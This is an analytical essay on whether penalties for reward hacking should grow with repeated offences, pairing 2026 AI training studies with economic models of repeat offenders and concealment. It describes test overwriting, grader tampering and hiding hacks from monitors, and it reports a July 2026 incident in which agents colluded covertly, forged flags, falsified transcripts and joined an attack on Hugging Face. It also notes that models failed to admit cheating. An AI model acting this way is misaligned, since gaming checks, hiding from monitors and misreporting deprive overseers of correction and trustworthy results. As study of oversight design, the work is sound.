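# Should penalties for reward hacking grow each time a model repeats it?

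## Reward hacking, penalties and what counts as a repeat

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing the intended task. It arises when developers train an AI model by trial and error against an automatic grader. Developers often respond by building a detector and deducting points from the attempts it flags. If the same hack recurs, they can keep the deduction the same or raise it.

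In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, programming problems such as finding the median of two sorted lists. The prompt included the name of the function the grader would call, `run_tests()`. If the model's answer defined its own function with that name, it replaced the real one, and the real tests never ran. The replacement could contain only a return statement, or print a few values without checking them. Passing earned 3.0 points and compiling earned another 0.5, so a broken solution with a fake test function earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. The model developed this behavior during training, without being prompted or fine-tuned to do it.

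*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as a gap between a true objective that nobody can measure directly and a proxy reward that stands in for it. The survey covers test rewriting and log tampering, but also long-windedness and flattery, which are harder to count. Overwriting a test function is easy to count because a model either does it or does not. In another of Wong and colleagues' set-ups, the model pads short biographies with invented facts, and the amount of invention varies. Someone has to choose a threshold for such behaviour before offences can be counted.

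### How a penalty enters training

The policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing actions. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, and the reward is the number the grader gives it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The trainer samples responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that higher-scoring responses become more probable. It then repeats these steps with the adjusted model.

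Wong and colleagues train for 400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems at every step. Suppose that on one hard problem, two rollouts overwrite the tests and the other 14 fail honestly. The two that cheat score 3.5 and the others at most 0.5, so the update makes overwriting slightly more likely. The next batch may contain three or four rollouts that cheat, which would make overwriting more likely still.

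Training can only reinforce behavior that the policy already sometimes produces. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for reciting a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to recite it after a plateau of about 40 steps, but a smaller model that started near 0.5% never did. Similarly, penalties apply only to hacks that the policy tries and that are detected.

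That something is the monitor, meaning any detector that judges whether a rollout or an agent's action is a hack or a violation. Wong and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and judges, which are language models that read the finished answer and grade it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, write the resulting reward as

R − λψ

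where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the penalty weight. Take a rollout that passes by cheating and draws a monitor score of 0.9. At λ = 0.5 it still earns 0.55, which beats the 0 or so that an honest failure earns, and training goes on favouring the hack. At λ = 2 it earns −0.8 and falls below the honest failure. Both teams train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each rollout against others for the same prompt; the difference is the rollout's advantage, and it sets how training changes the policy.

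Trainers must also decide whether the monitor should treat failed attempts as offences. An agent may delete a failing test and still fail because another test catches the bug. Jiang and colleagues label attempts and successful exploits separately. On held-out problems where the agent could edit the tests and the prompt invited shortcuts, they found 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes. A trainer who counts only successes would miss most of the conduct that the penalty is supposed to discourage.

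### Flat and escalating penalties

A flat penalty deducts the same amount for every detected offence. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking on arithmetic puzzles, uses the term this way and tests deductions of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. An escalating penalty grows with the number of earlier detected offences, and F_n is the deduction for the nth detected offence. The record is the stored count of earlier detected offences.

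| Schedule | 1st offence | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Escalating, by equal steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Escalating, by doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

The schedules are hard to compare because their totals differ. An offender on the doubling schedule faces steeper penalties over time, but also nearly four times as much punishment overall. To isolate the effect of escalation, an experimenter would have to keep the totals equal, for example by comparing penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a flat penalty of 2.5, which adds up to the same total over four offenses. *Countdown-Code* compares flat penalties of 0.25 and 0.75, so any conclusion about escalation drawn from it is an inference.

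Wong and colleagues also test a "progressive penalty", which rises with the monitor's score for the current rollout. The name can be confusing because the penalty doesn't take earlier offences into account. A first offence that looks blatant is penalised more heavily than a tenth that looks doubtful.

### Three meanings of "repeat"

A model can hack several times within one task. Coding agents work in turns, writing files, running the tests, reading the errors and revising. Jiang and colleagues allow three turns per problem, and an agent could tamper with the tests in each. A trainer could use the rollout's transcript as the record and deduct 1, then 2, then 4. But their labels describe only the final files, so three acts of tampering can get the same label as one. To keep a count, the monitor would have to judge each turn. This kind of training also usually gives the reward once, at the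 end, so the policy would receive a single deduction of 7, with no separate signal that the third act was penalized more than the first.

A hack can also recur across training steps. For example, the policy overwrites tests at step 50, the trainer penalises it, and the policy is overwriting tests again at step 150. "Repeat offence" is a somewhat loose term for this, because each rollout starts from a fresh prompt with no trace of earlier penalties. Any lasting effect of those penalties is in the policy's parameters, which training has updated a hundred times in between. The training pipeline would keep the record of repeats, most naturally as one count per type of hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) comes close to this. Its pipeline tracks the share of rollouts that show each unwanted habit, such as too many interjections between dashes.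 It introduces penalties partway through the run, discards some and later reintroduces them. A trainer could use the same records to increase a penalty each time it is reintroduced.

Deciding what counts as a repeat is a practical problem in this setting, because each step has 256 rollouts and 30 of them might cheat at once. If the penalty starts at one point and doubles with each detection, the thirtieth cheat receives a penalty of about 537 million points. A usable schedule would have to count by step or by longer phases of training, or cap the penalty.

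Finally, a deployed agent can offend again under the same identity, which is the closest match to a human repeat offender. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulate agents that compete for customers or share a fishery and can report each other for breaking the rules. Some file false reports to get rid of competitors. The more robust mechanisms give each agent a reliability score, which falls by increasing amounts if the agent keeps filing false reports. An agent that the mechanism removes earns nothing afterwards. Removal is a form of containment because it limits what an offender can do, whether or not the prospect of removal deterred it.

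*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) models an online marketplace in which the platform gives each selling agent a reputation between 0 and 1, shows it to the agent as a star rating, and updates it every round. The platform cannot observe false product claims, only complaints, some of which are mistaken. With deployed agents, then, the platform keeps the record and ties it to an identity, so an operator who can open a new account starts with no record. The agent's parameters need not change in this setting, so a penalty short of removal can influence the agent only through what it can read about its own standing.

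### Certainty, severity and anticipation

Certainty is the probability that an offence is penalised, and severity is the size of the penalty. The expected penalty is their product, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points and a one-in-two chance of losing 4 both give an expected penalty of 2 points. Wong and colleagues vary severity by setting the deduction at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct answer. They raise certainty by lowering the score at which the monitor flags a rollout, which catches more hacks but also flags more innocent work.

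Whether a hack scores higher on average than an honest attempt depends on the monitor's accuracy and the size of the deduction. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a deduction of 3.0, a hack earns 3.5 points one time in ten and 0.5 points otherwise, an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, which is worth 1.55 points on average, and loses 0.3 to false alarms, so it scores higher, at 1.25. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, the hack scores higher, averaging 1.4 against 0.65. Doubling the deduction to 6.0 puts the honest attempt ahead again, but both averages are now negative, at −0.25 for the honest attempt and −0.7 for the hack. A larger deduction can therefore make up for poor detection, but it also punishes honest attempts more heavily when the monitor is wrong. Economists use the term over-deterrence for cases where penalties that are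 too large, or that fall on the wrong acts, suppress useful or innocent behaviour.

Under an escalating schedule, a false alarm also increases the penalty for the next one, because the record includes everything the monitor flagged, whether or not the agent did anything wrong. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest work, the rate Wong and colleagues set for their standard probe, and its errors are independent, an agent has a 64% chance of at least one entry on its record after 20 honest tasks.

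All of these calculations treat hacking as a gamble by a model that knows the odds. Laws against theft work partly this way, since people have some idea how a second conviction would be punished and may hold back as a result. A training penalty can work without such foresight. It lowers the score of a completed rollout, and the update then makes similar rollouts rarer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" and does so without ever reasoning about reward. Telling such a model about a higher penalty would probably change its behavior little, but applying the penalty in training could change it more.

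Information about what a grader rewards does affect how other models behave. Højmark and colleagues took checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, who prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how much the grader's supposed preference affects it, and this difference grew from early to late checkpoints. In a separate demonstration, a late checkpoint had to produce a random odd number. Stray metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

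A reward-seeking policy could anticipate some penalties, but perhaps not all of them. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety lab Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. Such a policy has no reason to hold back now if hacking only raises the penalty for hacks in later episodes, but it might have one if the penalty rises within a single task.

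### The July 2026 incident

A recent case shows how much an anticipated penalty can matter. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared package repository, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the evaluation nonprofit's staff and a researcher from Redwood. Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could produce one without breaking into anything.

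The agents inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag by an unintended route. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it. They looked for ways to fake or erase parts of their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contain falsified command outputs, all of them small tests. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

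The agents used the word "poisoned" for any agent that had already seen its flag. Poisoned agents sometimes volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs, and were told in one recruiting message that they had no score left to lose. Marginal deterrence is the reason to commit a lesser offence instead of a worse one. It exists only if the worse offence carries a heavier penalty, so an agent that already expects to score nothing has no such reason.

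In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more frequent over the training runs behind these models. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed altered the logs available to its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with the falsified outputs that METR found. This disagreement matters for an escalating penalty because an agent that can edit the record can lower its own next penalty.

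Nobody raised a penalty during the incident, so we can't tell from it what escalation would have done. Models from more than one company cheat. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit to it when asked. Trainers and overseers will keep catching hacks that they have already penalised. Does a penalty that grows with each detection end the hack, or does it lead to concealment, where the model keeps hacking in a way the monitor is less likely to detect?

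## Economic models of penalties for repeat offenders

Most legal systems punish a second offence more heavily than a first. In the United States, workplace-safety law allows up to ten times the base penalty for a repeat violation, and the Clean Water Act doubles it, as Dana notes in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (2001). Economists have struggled to explain this escalation, but several have found conditions under which it makes sense. Some of those conditions could hold for AI models in training or for deployed agents, and others plainly do not.

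### The baseline

In the standard economic account, a person offends if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If polluting a river does $1,000 of harm and inspectors catch one polluter in four, the fine is $4,000 and the expected fine is $1,000. A factory then pollutes only if doing so would save it more than $1,000.

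This formula doesn't include the factory's record. A second spill does as much harm as the first, so it calls for the same fine, and a higher one would deter spills that save a factory more than the harm they cause. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, compares repeat crimes to repeat purchases, for which sellers don't charge customers extra.

This argument counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which makes little sense for reward hacking, since the 3.5 points a model earns for a fake test function are worth nothing to anyone. But ignoring the gain doesn't justify escalation either. If an offence is always undesirable, the authorities can set the first penalty above any offender's expected gain, and then no rational person offends even once. Penalties don't deter anyone who still offends, and as Miceli points out, threatening that person with a heavier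 penalty achieves nothing. So a case for escalation has to explain why the first penalty cannot, or should not, be high enough to deter every rational offender.

### When the total is capped

One obvious limit is what the offender can pay. It turns out to favour penalties that fall.

Suppose a person has two opportunities to offend, the chance of detection is 0.5 each time, and the fines for a first and a second detected offence must add up to 10. Someone who offends both times has a one-in-four chance of paying nothing, a one-in-two chance of paying only the first fine, and a one-in-four chance of paying both. The expected payment is 5 if the fines are 5 and 5, 3.5 if they are 2 and 8, and 7.5 if they are 10 and 0. Escalation deters less here because it puts most of the total on the second fine, which the offender pays a third as often as the first.

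Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, works out the general case. With fines s₁ and s₂, a person who offends twice expects to pay

p·s₁ + p[(1 − p)·s₁ + p·s₂]

The term before the brackets is the expected fine for the first offence. The brackets cover the second offence, for which the fine is s₁ if the first went undetected and s₂ if it was detected.

Emons also lets people change their plans after the first period. Under the 2/8 schedule, someone who gains 1.5 from each offence does best by offending until first detected and then stopping, so they never pay the 8. Under the 10/0 schedule, the tempting plan is to offend once and, if fined, offend again, because the second fine is 0. The figures in the last two columns below come from Emons's conditions, which allow for all such plans. The first two columns of figures assume a detection chance of 0.5.

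| Fines (first/second) | Expected payment for two offences | Largest gain per offence that the fines deter | Detection chance needed to deter a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/8 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5/5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 10/0 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 25% |

Emons concludes that, because detection is expensive, the first fine should take everything the offender owns and the second should be zero. Leaving the second offence unpunished does no harm if nobody commits a first, but Emons concedes that anyone the first fine fails to deter will always repeat. In *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, Emons (2004) finds that a government would keep to this schedule after a first offence if the gain and the harm from the offence are not too large, and that equal fines are optimal otherwise.

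Leaving the second offence unpunished is a serious problem in training. A policy typically starts hacking before anyone penalises it, and a trainer who deducted points only for the first detected hack would keep rewarding every later one. The cap on total penalties is also artificial in training, because a trainer can deduct points at every step without exhausting a fixed supply. Emons notes that when the limit applies to each period separately, the best schedule is typically the maximum fine both times. A capped total fits a deployed agent better. If an online seller's reputation can only fall from 1 to 0, a platform that takes most of it for the first offence has little left to take for the second.

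### Accidents and mistaken convictions

*Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) presents a later model in which even law-abiding people sometimes offend by accident. In this model, fines should rise for repeat offenders if the benefit from the crime is large, but should still fall if it is small.

A version of the earlier example shows why. Suppose honest people offend by accident in one period out of five, habitual offenders do so in every period, and the fines again add up to 10. The incentive to stay honest is the difference between the two groups' expected fines. At a detection chance of 0.5, the 10/0 schedule costs habitual offenders 7.5 and honest people 1.9, a difference of 5.6, while the 2/8 schedule produces a difference of only 3.0. At a detection chance of 0.9, the 10/0 schedule costs them 9.9 and 3.3, a difference of 6.6, while the 2/8 schedule costs them 8.5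 and 0.9, a difference of 7.5. Habitual offenders still pay less under the rising schedule, but honest people's expected fines fall by more, because they rarely have two accidents that are both detected. Deterring a crime with a large benefit requires a high chance of detection, so the size of the benefit determines which schedule is better.

A monitor that reads every rollout could plausibly detect some hacks 90% of the time, a rate few police forces can reach for any crime. In that respect, training is closer than criminal law to the conditions for rising penalties. But Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, objects that the result depends on people choosing once, at the start, whether to always offend on purpose or never do so. That assumption doesn't fit a policy that cheats on hard problems and works honestly on easy ones.

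Enforcement mistakes can also justify higher penalties for repeat offences. In a model by Chu, Hu and Huang, which Emons summarises, courts sometimes convict innocent people. Cutting the fine for a first offence and slightly raising it for a repeat leaves deterrence unchanged, but innocent people lose less because two wrongful convictions are rarer than one. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest work, an honest agent that completes two tasks has about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once and a 0.25% chance of being flagged twice.

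That advantage disappears as the record gets longer. After 100 tasks, the same agent has a 96% chance of two or more false entries, so penalties that rise with the raw count would treat nearly every busy agent as a repeat offender. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991) describes an older result by Rubinstein that suggests punishing only people whose long-run record is unreasonably bad. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate, honest work would produce about five flags in 100 tasks, so 20 flags would be far more than false alarms alone would explain.

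Guerra and Nilssen (2022), in *Optimal sentencing with recurring crimes and adjudication errors*, consider both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions. In their model, offenders commit a crime in every period they are free, so prison prevents crime only by confining them. Longer sentences prevent more crime but also keep more innocent people locked up. Suppose 5% of the population are offenders, the police arrest 5% of people who are free in each period, and courts wrongly acquit 5% of the guilty and wrongly convict 5% of the innocent. Suppose also that a crime costs society twice as much as imprisoning an innocent person for one period. Their formula then gives an optimal sentence of about 9.4 periods. If the rate of wrongful acquittals doubles to 10%, the optimal sentence falls to 9.1, because each added period now confines fewer offenders for the same number of innocent people. If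 the rate of wrongful convictions doubles instead, the optimal sentence is zero.

Guerra and Nilssen give every convict the same sentence, so they don't test escalation, but they do address removal, its usual last step. A deployed agent with fixed parameters may hack whenever it gets the chance, much like the offenders in their model. Their result implies that a platform with an unreliable monitor should be reluctant to ban agents for long periods.

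### Raising the stakes of a first offence

Penalties that rise with each offence also give people a reason to keep a clean record. *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) shows that a person deciding whether to commit a first offence will consider both the immediate fine and the higher fine for any later offence.

Suppose the fine is 4 for a first offence and 8 for a repeat offence, and the chance of detection is 0.5. Suppose also that a person would gain 5 from offending next year, so they will offend then whichever fine applies. Offending this year carries an expected fine of 2. It also carries a 0.5 chance of a record, which would raise next year's expected fine from 2 to 4 and so adds 1 to the expected cost. The total expected cost of offending this year is therefore 3, the same as under a single fine of 6.

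Harsher penalties for repeat offenders help only if the existing penalties deter too little. Polinsky and Shavell expect that to be common, since authorities tolerate some offending to save on detection. But as Miceli points out, repeat offenders pay the maximum fine both times under their solution. Only people whose first detected offence comes late pay less, so no individual's fine ever rises.

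Raising the penalty for repeat offences makes more sense when the first penalty has to be low. *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted*, by Müller and Schmitz, finds that lawmakers in this situation should typically punish repeat offenders more than the repeat offence alone would justify, because the prospect of the heavier penalty also deters first offences. Trainers can face a similar restriction if their monitor is error-prone, which is a reason to keep the first deduction small. But a heavy second penalty can deter a first offence only if the offender anticipates it, and a model in training may not.

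### Records as evidence about the offender

A record can also help an enforcer who cannot see how strongly someone is inclined to offend. Polinsky and Rubinfeld divide the gain from an offence into an acceptable part, which counts as a benefit to society, and an illicit part, which does not. For a speeding driver, the acceptable gain changes from trip to trip, depending on whether the driver is rushing to a hospital or to a golf game. The illicit gain, which is the thrill of endangering others, stays the same.

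In their numerical example, speeding does $7,500 of harm and detection is certain. A driver's acceptable gain, from having a good reason to speed, is $5,000 or $10,000. The illicit gain, from the thrill, is $15,000 or $25,000. Each value is equally likely. Ideally, people would speed only when the acceptable gain is $10,000, since only then does it exceed the harm. A fine between $20,000 and $25,000 fails to stop thrill-seekers on trivial trips, whose total gain is $30,000. A fine between $30,000 and $35,000 stops them, but it also stops calmer drivers with good reasons, who gain $25,000. Charging the lower fine for a first offense and the higher one for a repeat produces a social benefit of $1,875 per person over two periods, compared with $1,250 if either fine is used for every offense.

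The result depends on which gain is fixed. If the thrill varies and the acceptable gain stays constant, people who offend twice tend to have good reasons, and fines that fall with each offense do best, at $1,562 compared with $625 for rising fines. If both gains vary, or both are fixed, a flat fine is optimal.

A trainer would probably learn little from a record in this way. All the rollouts in a training step come from one policy, and the trainer can estimate how likely that policy is to hack by sampling it a few hundred times. But a platform that hosts agents from many operators usually cannot inspect or test them privately, so past violations may be its best evidence of which agents are likely to cheat again.

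Miceli uses a similar idea in a model without acceptable gains. The enforcer doesn't know how much each offender gains, punishment is costly, and some offenders can't be deterred. A low first penalty saves money on punishing people who would offend anyway. The second penalty is then just high enough to deter those who respond to penalties. Miceli finds that this works better than a heavy first penalty if enough offenders can't be deterred.

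The paper's cost formulas undercut that conclusion. Suppose each offence does 10 units of harm, deterrable offenders gain 6, each unit of punishment costs society one unit, and 70% of potential offenders are undeterrable. Over two periods, never punishing anyone costs society 20 per potential offender, penalties of 0 and then 6 cost 21.2, and penalties of 12 and then 0 cost 22.4. The cost of the rising schedule always lies exactly halfway between the other two, so it has the lowest cost only because Miceli rules out complete leniency by assumption.

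In *Escalating penalties*, Endres and Rundshagen (2012) also justify rising sanctions by the cost of punishment. In their model, an authority tries to minimize that cost while keeping offending below a tolerable level. The cost matters less in training, where subtracting points from a reward takes almost no resources, though false alarms can still do harm.

### Who learns more from an offence

In all of these arguments, the chance of detection, p, stays the same from one offence to the next. If p changes, so does the fine under the baseline formula h/p.

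Mungan assumes that offenders learn to evade detection. Having offended once lowers the chance of detection by E, and a conviction lowers it by a further X, because the offender now knows what went wrong. Enforcers learn too, and what they know about a convicted person raises the chance by L. Escalation is optimal if and only if

E/(2 − p) + X > L

Suppose the harm is 10, p is 0.5, E and X are both 0.1, and L is 0.05. The chance of detecting someone with a record is then 0.35, and the fine should rise from 21.4 for a first detected offence to 28.6 for a second. If enforcers learn more, so that L is 0.25, the chance is 0.55 and a second fine of 18.2 is enough. Mungan thinks offenders probably learn more than enforcers do in minor offences such as speeding, littering and fare-dodging, where it isn't worth the authorities' time to study individuals.

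Something like X could occur in training. A penalty makes the flagged version of a hack rarer but doesn't affect unflagged versions, so the remaining hacks are harder for the same monitor to catch. By Mungan's reasoning, the penalty for those hacks should then be larger. However, Mungan treats E and X as fixed regardless of the fine. If heavier penalties lead to more concealment, raising the penalty to make up for a low chance of detection lowers that chance further.

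Dana argues that people with records are usually easier to catch. Police have the fingerprints of a convicted burglar, and inspectors who have prosecuted a company for illegal dumping know where it parks its trucks. If a violation does $200 of harm and the chance of detection rises from 0.2 for a first offence to 0.3 for a second, the optimal fine falls from $1,000 to about $667. Dana also gives two psychological reasons for falling penalties. People remember a recent punishment vividly, and people with clean records underestimate their chance of being caught.

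Dana considers the case for declining penalties strongest for regulatory offences, which often stay hidden until an audit. Reward hacking is closer to these than to burglary, since the tests pass and nobody complains. Once a trainer has seen a model overwrite `run_tests()`, a simple check will find most later attempts. The trainer can also retrain the monitor on every hack it catches, which raises L. If that makes a familiar hack nearly certain to be caught, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain.

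Whether a repeated hack deserves a larger or smaller penalty depends on whether it is the same hack or a disguised version of it, which a count of past detections does not show. According to Miceli's survey, Garoupa and Jellal suggest that a low initial penalty may be worthwhile because enforcers learn from the early crimes it allows. A trainer with an immature monitor might likewise prefer to let some hacks happen openly and study them first.

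### Penalties that teach

Dana also offers two reasons why lawmakers might escalate penalties anyway. A first conviction for securities fraud damages a person's reputation far more than a fourth, so rising legal penalties may only offset falling social ones, keeping the total punishment roughly level. Escalation may also help persuade people that an act is morally wrong, and some of them will then stop without calculating the risk.

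Miceli (2023), in *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties*, turns the moral argument into a formal model. Some offenders don't know that the act is illegal, and a single conviction stops them for good, however light the sentence. The others know the law and weigh gains against penalties. Courts cannot tell the groups apart. The best rising schedule imposes nothing but the conviction itself for a first offence, and a penalty equal to the offender's gain for a second. It beats a uniformly harsh schedule if the share of unknowing offenders is at least

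h/(h + cb)

where b is the gain and c is the cost to society of each unit of punishment. With a harm of 10, a gain of 6 and c equal to 1, the threshold is 62.5%. If punishment costs only a tenth as much, the threshold rises to 94%, because there is less to save by being lenient.

A model may not know that a shortcut counts as cheating, especially if its instructions are vague. A deployed agent could learn this from a written warning if it can read its record and is inclined to follow rules it knows. But a policy in training cannot learn from a flag that carries no penalty, because if the reward doesn't change, the update is the same as if the monitor had missed the cheating.

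After reviewing this literature, Miceli concludes that economic models miss an important reason escalating penalties are so common: they "just 'feel right'". Emons also wonders whether fairness and morality explain the practice better than deterrence. If so, its popularity in criminal law is weak evidence that it would work on a model.

### Which assumptions could hold for AI

In the table, "trained model" means a policy still in training, and "record-carrying agent" means a deployed one.

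| Economic model | Main assumption | Favours | Could a trained model meet it? | Could a record-carrying agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emons, capped total | Both fines come out of a fixed sum, and offenders plan ahead | Falling penalties | Poorly: the trainer can always deduct more | Yes, if it has a limited reputation or budget to lose and plans ahead |
| Emons, accidents | Honest people sometimes offend by accident, and the gain from crime is large | Rising penalties | Partly: accidents occur, but one policy can mix honest work with hacking | Partly, if its operator commits it to honesty or cheating from the start |
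| Guerra and Nilssen | Offenders repeat whenever free, and courts make both kinds of error | Shorter removal when errors are common | No: penalties change the policy | Yes, if it ignores its record |
| Polinsky and Shavell | Offenders foresee the higher later fine | Harsher treatment of people with records | Only if the policy looks ahead to later penalties | Yes, if it knows the schedule and values future earnings |
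| Polinsky and Rubinfeld | Inclination to offend is fixed and hidden | Rising penalties | No: the trainer can measure it by sampling | Yes, if the platform cannot test it privately |
| Miceli, uncertain enforcers | Punishment is costly, many offenders are undeterrable, and complete leniency is not an option | Rising penalties | Unlikely: deductions are cheap and training can change the behaviour | Possibly, if many agents ignore penalties |
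| Mungan | Offenders learn evasion faster than enforcers learn detection | Rising penalties | Yes, especially if the monitor never changes | Yes, if it remembers what led to earlier flags |
| Dana | A record makes the next offence easier to detect | Falling penalties | Yes, if the same hack recurs and the trainer updates the monitor | Yes, if the platform audits past offenders more often |
| Miceli, law as teacher | Most offenders do not know the rule and stop after one conviction | Rising penalties, from zero | No: a zero penalty leaves the update unchanged | Yes, if it reads the warning and follows it |

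## Models of marginal deterrence and concealment

Most economic models of repeat offending give the offender two choices, to offend or to obey. An AI agent can usually also choose how serious a hack to attempt and whether to put effort into hiding it. A penalty that grows with each detection may therefore change how the agent cheats without stopping it from cheating.

### Mild and grave hacks

The best-known argument for keeping small penalties small comes from Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970). Stigler argues that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. Expected penalties therefore have to rise with the gain from an offence, so that nobody profits by committing a larger one instead. Critics of three-strikes laws make the same argument about penalties based on an offender's record, since under these laws a third lesser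 felony can be punished as severely as a grave one.

In coding tasks, a mild hack might be special-casing one test by adding a line that recognises its input and returns the expected answer. A grave hack would be altering the grader so that anything passes. Suppose a problem is too hard to solve honestly, so honest work earns nothing, while special-casing earns a reward of 0.6 and altering the grader earns 1. The monitor catches either hack 80% of the time. The penalty is always 1 for altering the grader, but for special-casing it starts at 0.2 and doubles with each detection.

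| Earlier detections | Penalty for special-casing | Average payoff from special-casing | Average payoff from altering the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

After two detections, the agent switches from special-casing to altering the grader. The penalty is then 0.8 for special-casing and 1 for altering the grader. This gap is too small because altering the grader earns 0.4 more before penalties, so with 80% detection its penalty has to be at least 0.5 higher. The trainer could prevent the switch by raising both penalties together. If the penalty for altering the grader were always 1 higher than the penalty for special-casing, altering the grader would never be the better hack, and after two detections honest work would be better than either.

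Shavell (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, shows that when people choose among several offences, penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm to steer those who offend anyway towards less harmful offences. The result assumes that general enforcement catches every offence at the same rate. If the authorities can target each offence separately, the best penalties are equal. A trainer who can check whether the test files have changed may therefore not need a special penalty for changing them.

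Keeping a gap between the penalties for minor and serious acts requires leniency toward the minor ones. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) presents a model in which expected penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and some very minor acts should be legal. Doubling the penalty for each small shortcut instead makes the penalties for minor acts rise quickly.

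A tougher policy can raise all penalties equally or make them rise faster with the seriousness of the offence, and the two can have opposite effects. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *Crime and punishment*, study price-fixing cartels whose members can report each other in return for a lower fine. If fines rise by the same amount for every cartel, members spend more on avoiding detection, for instance by using unregistered phones and meeting abroad. With detection less likely, a larger overcharge becomes worthwhile. If fines instead rise faster with the size of the overcharge, the overcharge falls. The perverse effect of the uniform increase depends partly on the option to report, and it weakens if cartels keep their profits after detection. A penalty that grows with repetition but ignores how serious each hack is resembles the uniform increase, because a long record adds the same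 amount to the penalty for any hack.

Penalties that grow with the number of offences may also encourage larger hacks. Stigler notes that someone with a 10% risk of conviction for each offence has a 65% chance of at least one conviction after ten, which is a reason to commit a few large crimes instead of many small ones. Counting offences adds to that incentive, because ten small hacks can move an agent up the penalty schedule while one large hack leaves it near the bottom.

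### The economics of hiding

Since Gary Becker's 1968 article founded the field, economists have often recommended very high fines. A fine costs society almost nothing to impose, so a high one can replace expensive policing. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, points out that offenders can spend resources to avoid getting caught. That spending is a cost, so the highest possible fine is not always best.

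Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, set this out in formulas. An offender who faces a penalty s chooses an amount of hiding effort, x, to minimise

p(x)·s + x

where p(x) is the chance of detection, which falls as x rises, but by less and less. The offender keeps adding effort until one more unit saves exactly one unit of expected penalty. When s rises, each reduction in p is worth more, so x rises too.

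Suppose p(x) = 0.8/(1 + 10x), which means that the monitor catches 80% of hacks if the agent makes no effort to hide.

| Penalty | Hiding effort | Chance of detection | Total expected cost of a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 10% | 1.5 |

Each fourfold increase in the penalty halves the chance of detection. The overall loss from hacking still rises, so the penalty still deters, but a sixteenfold increase in the penalty raises that loss only fivefold.

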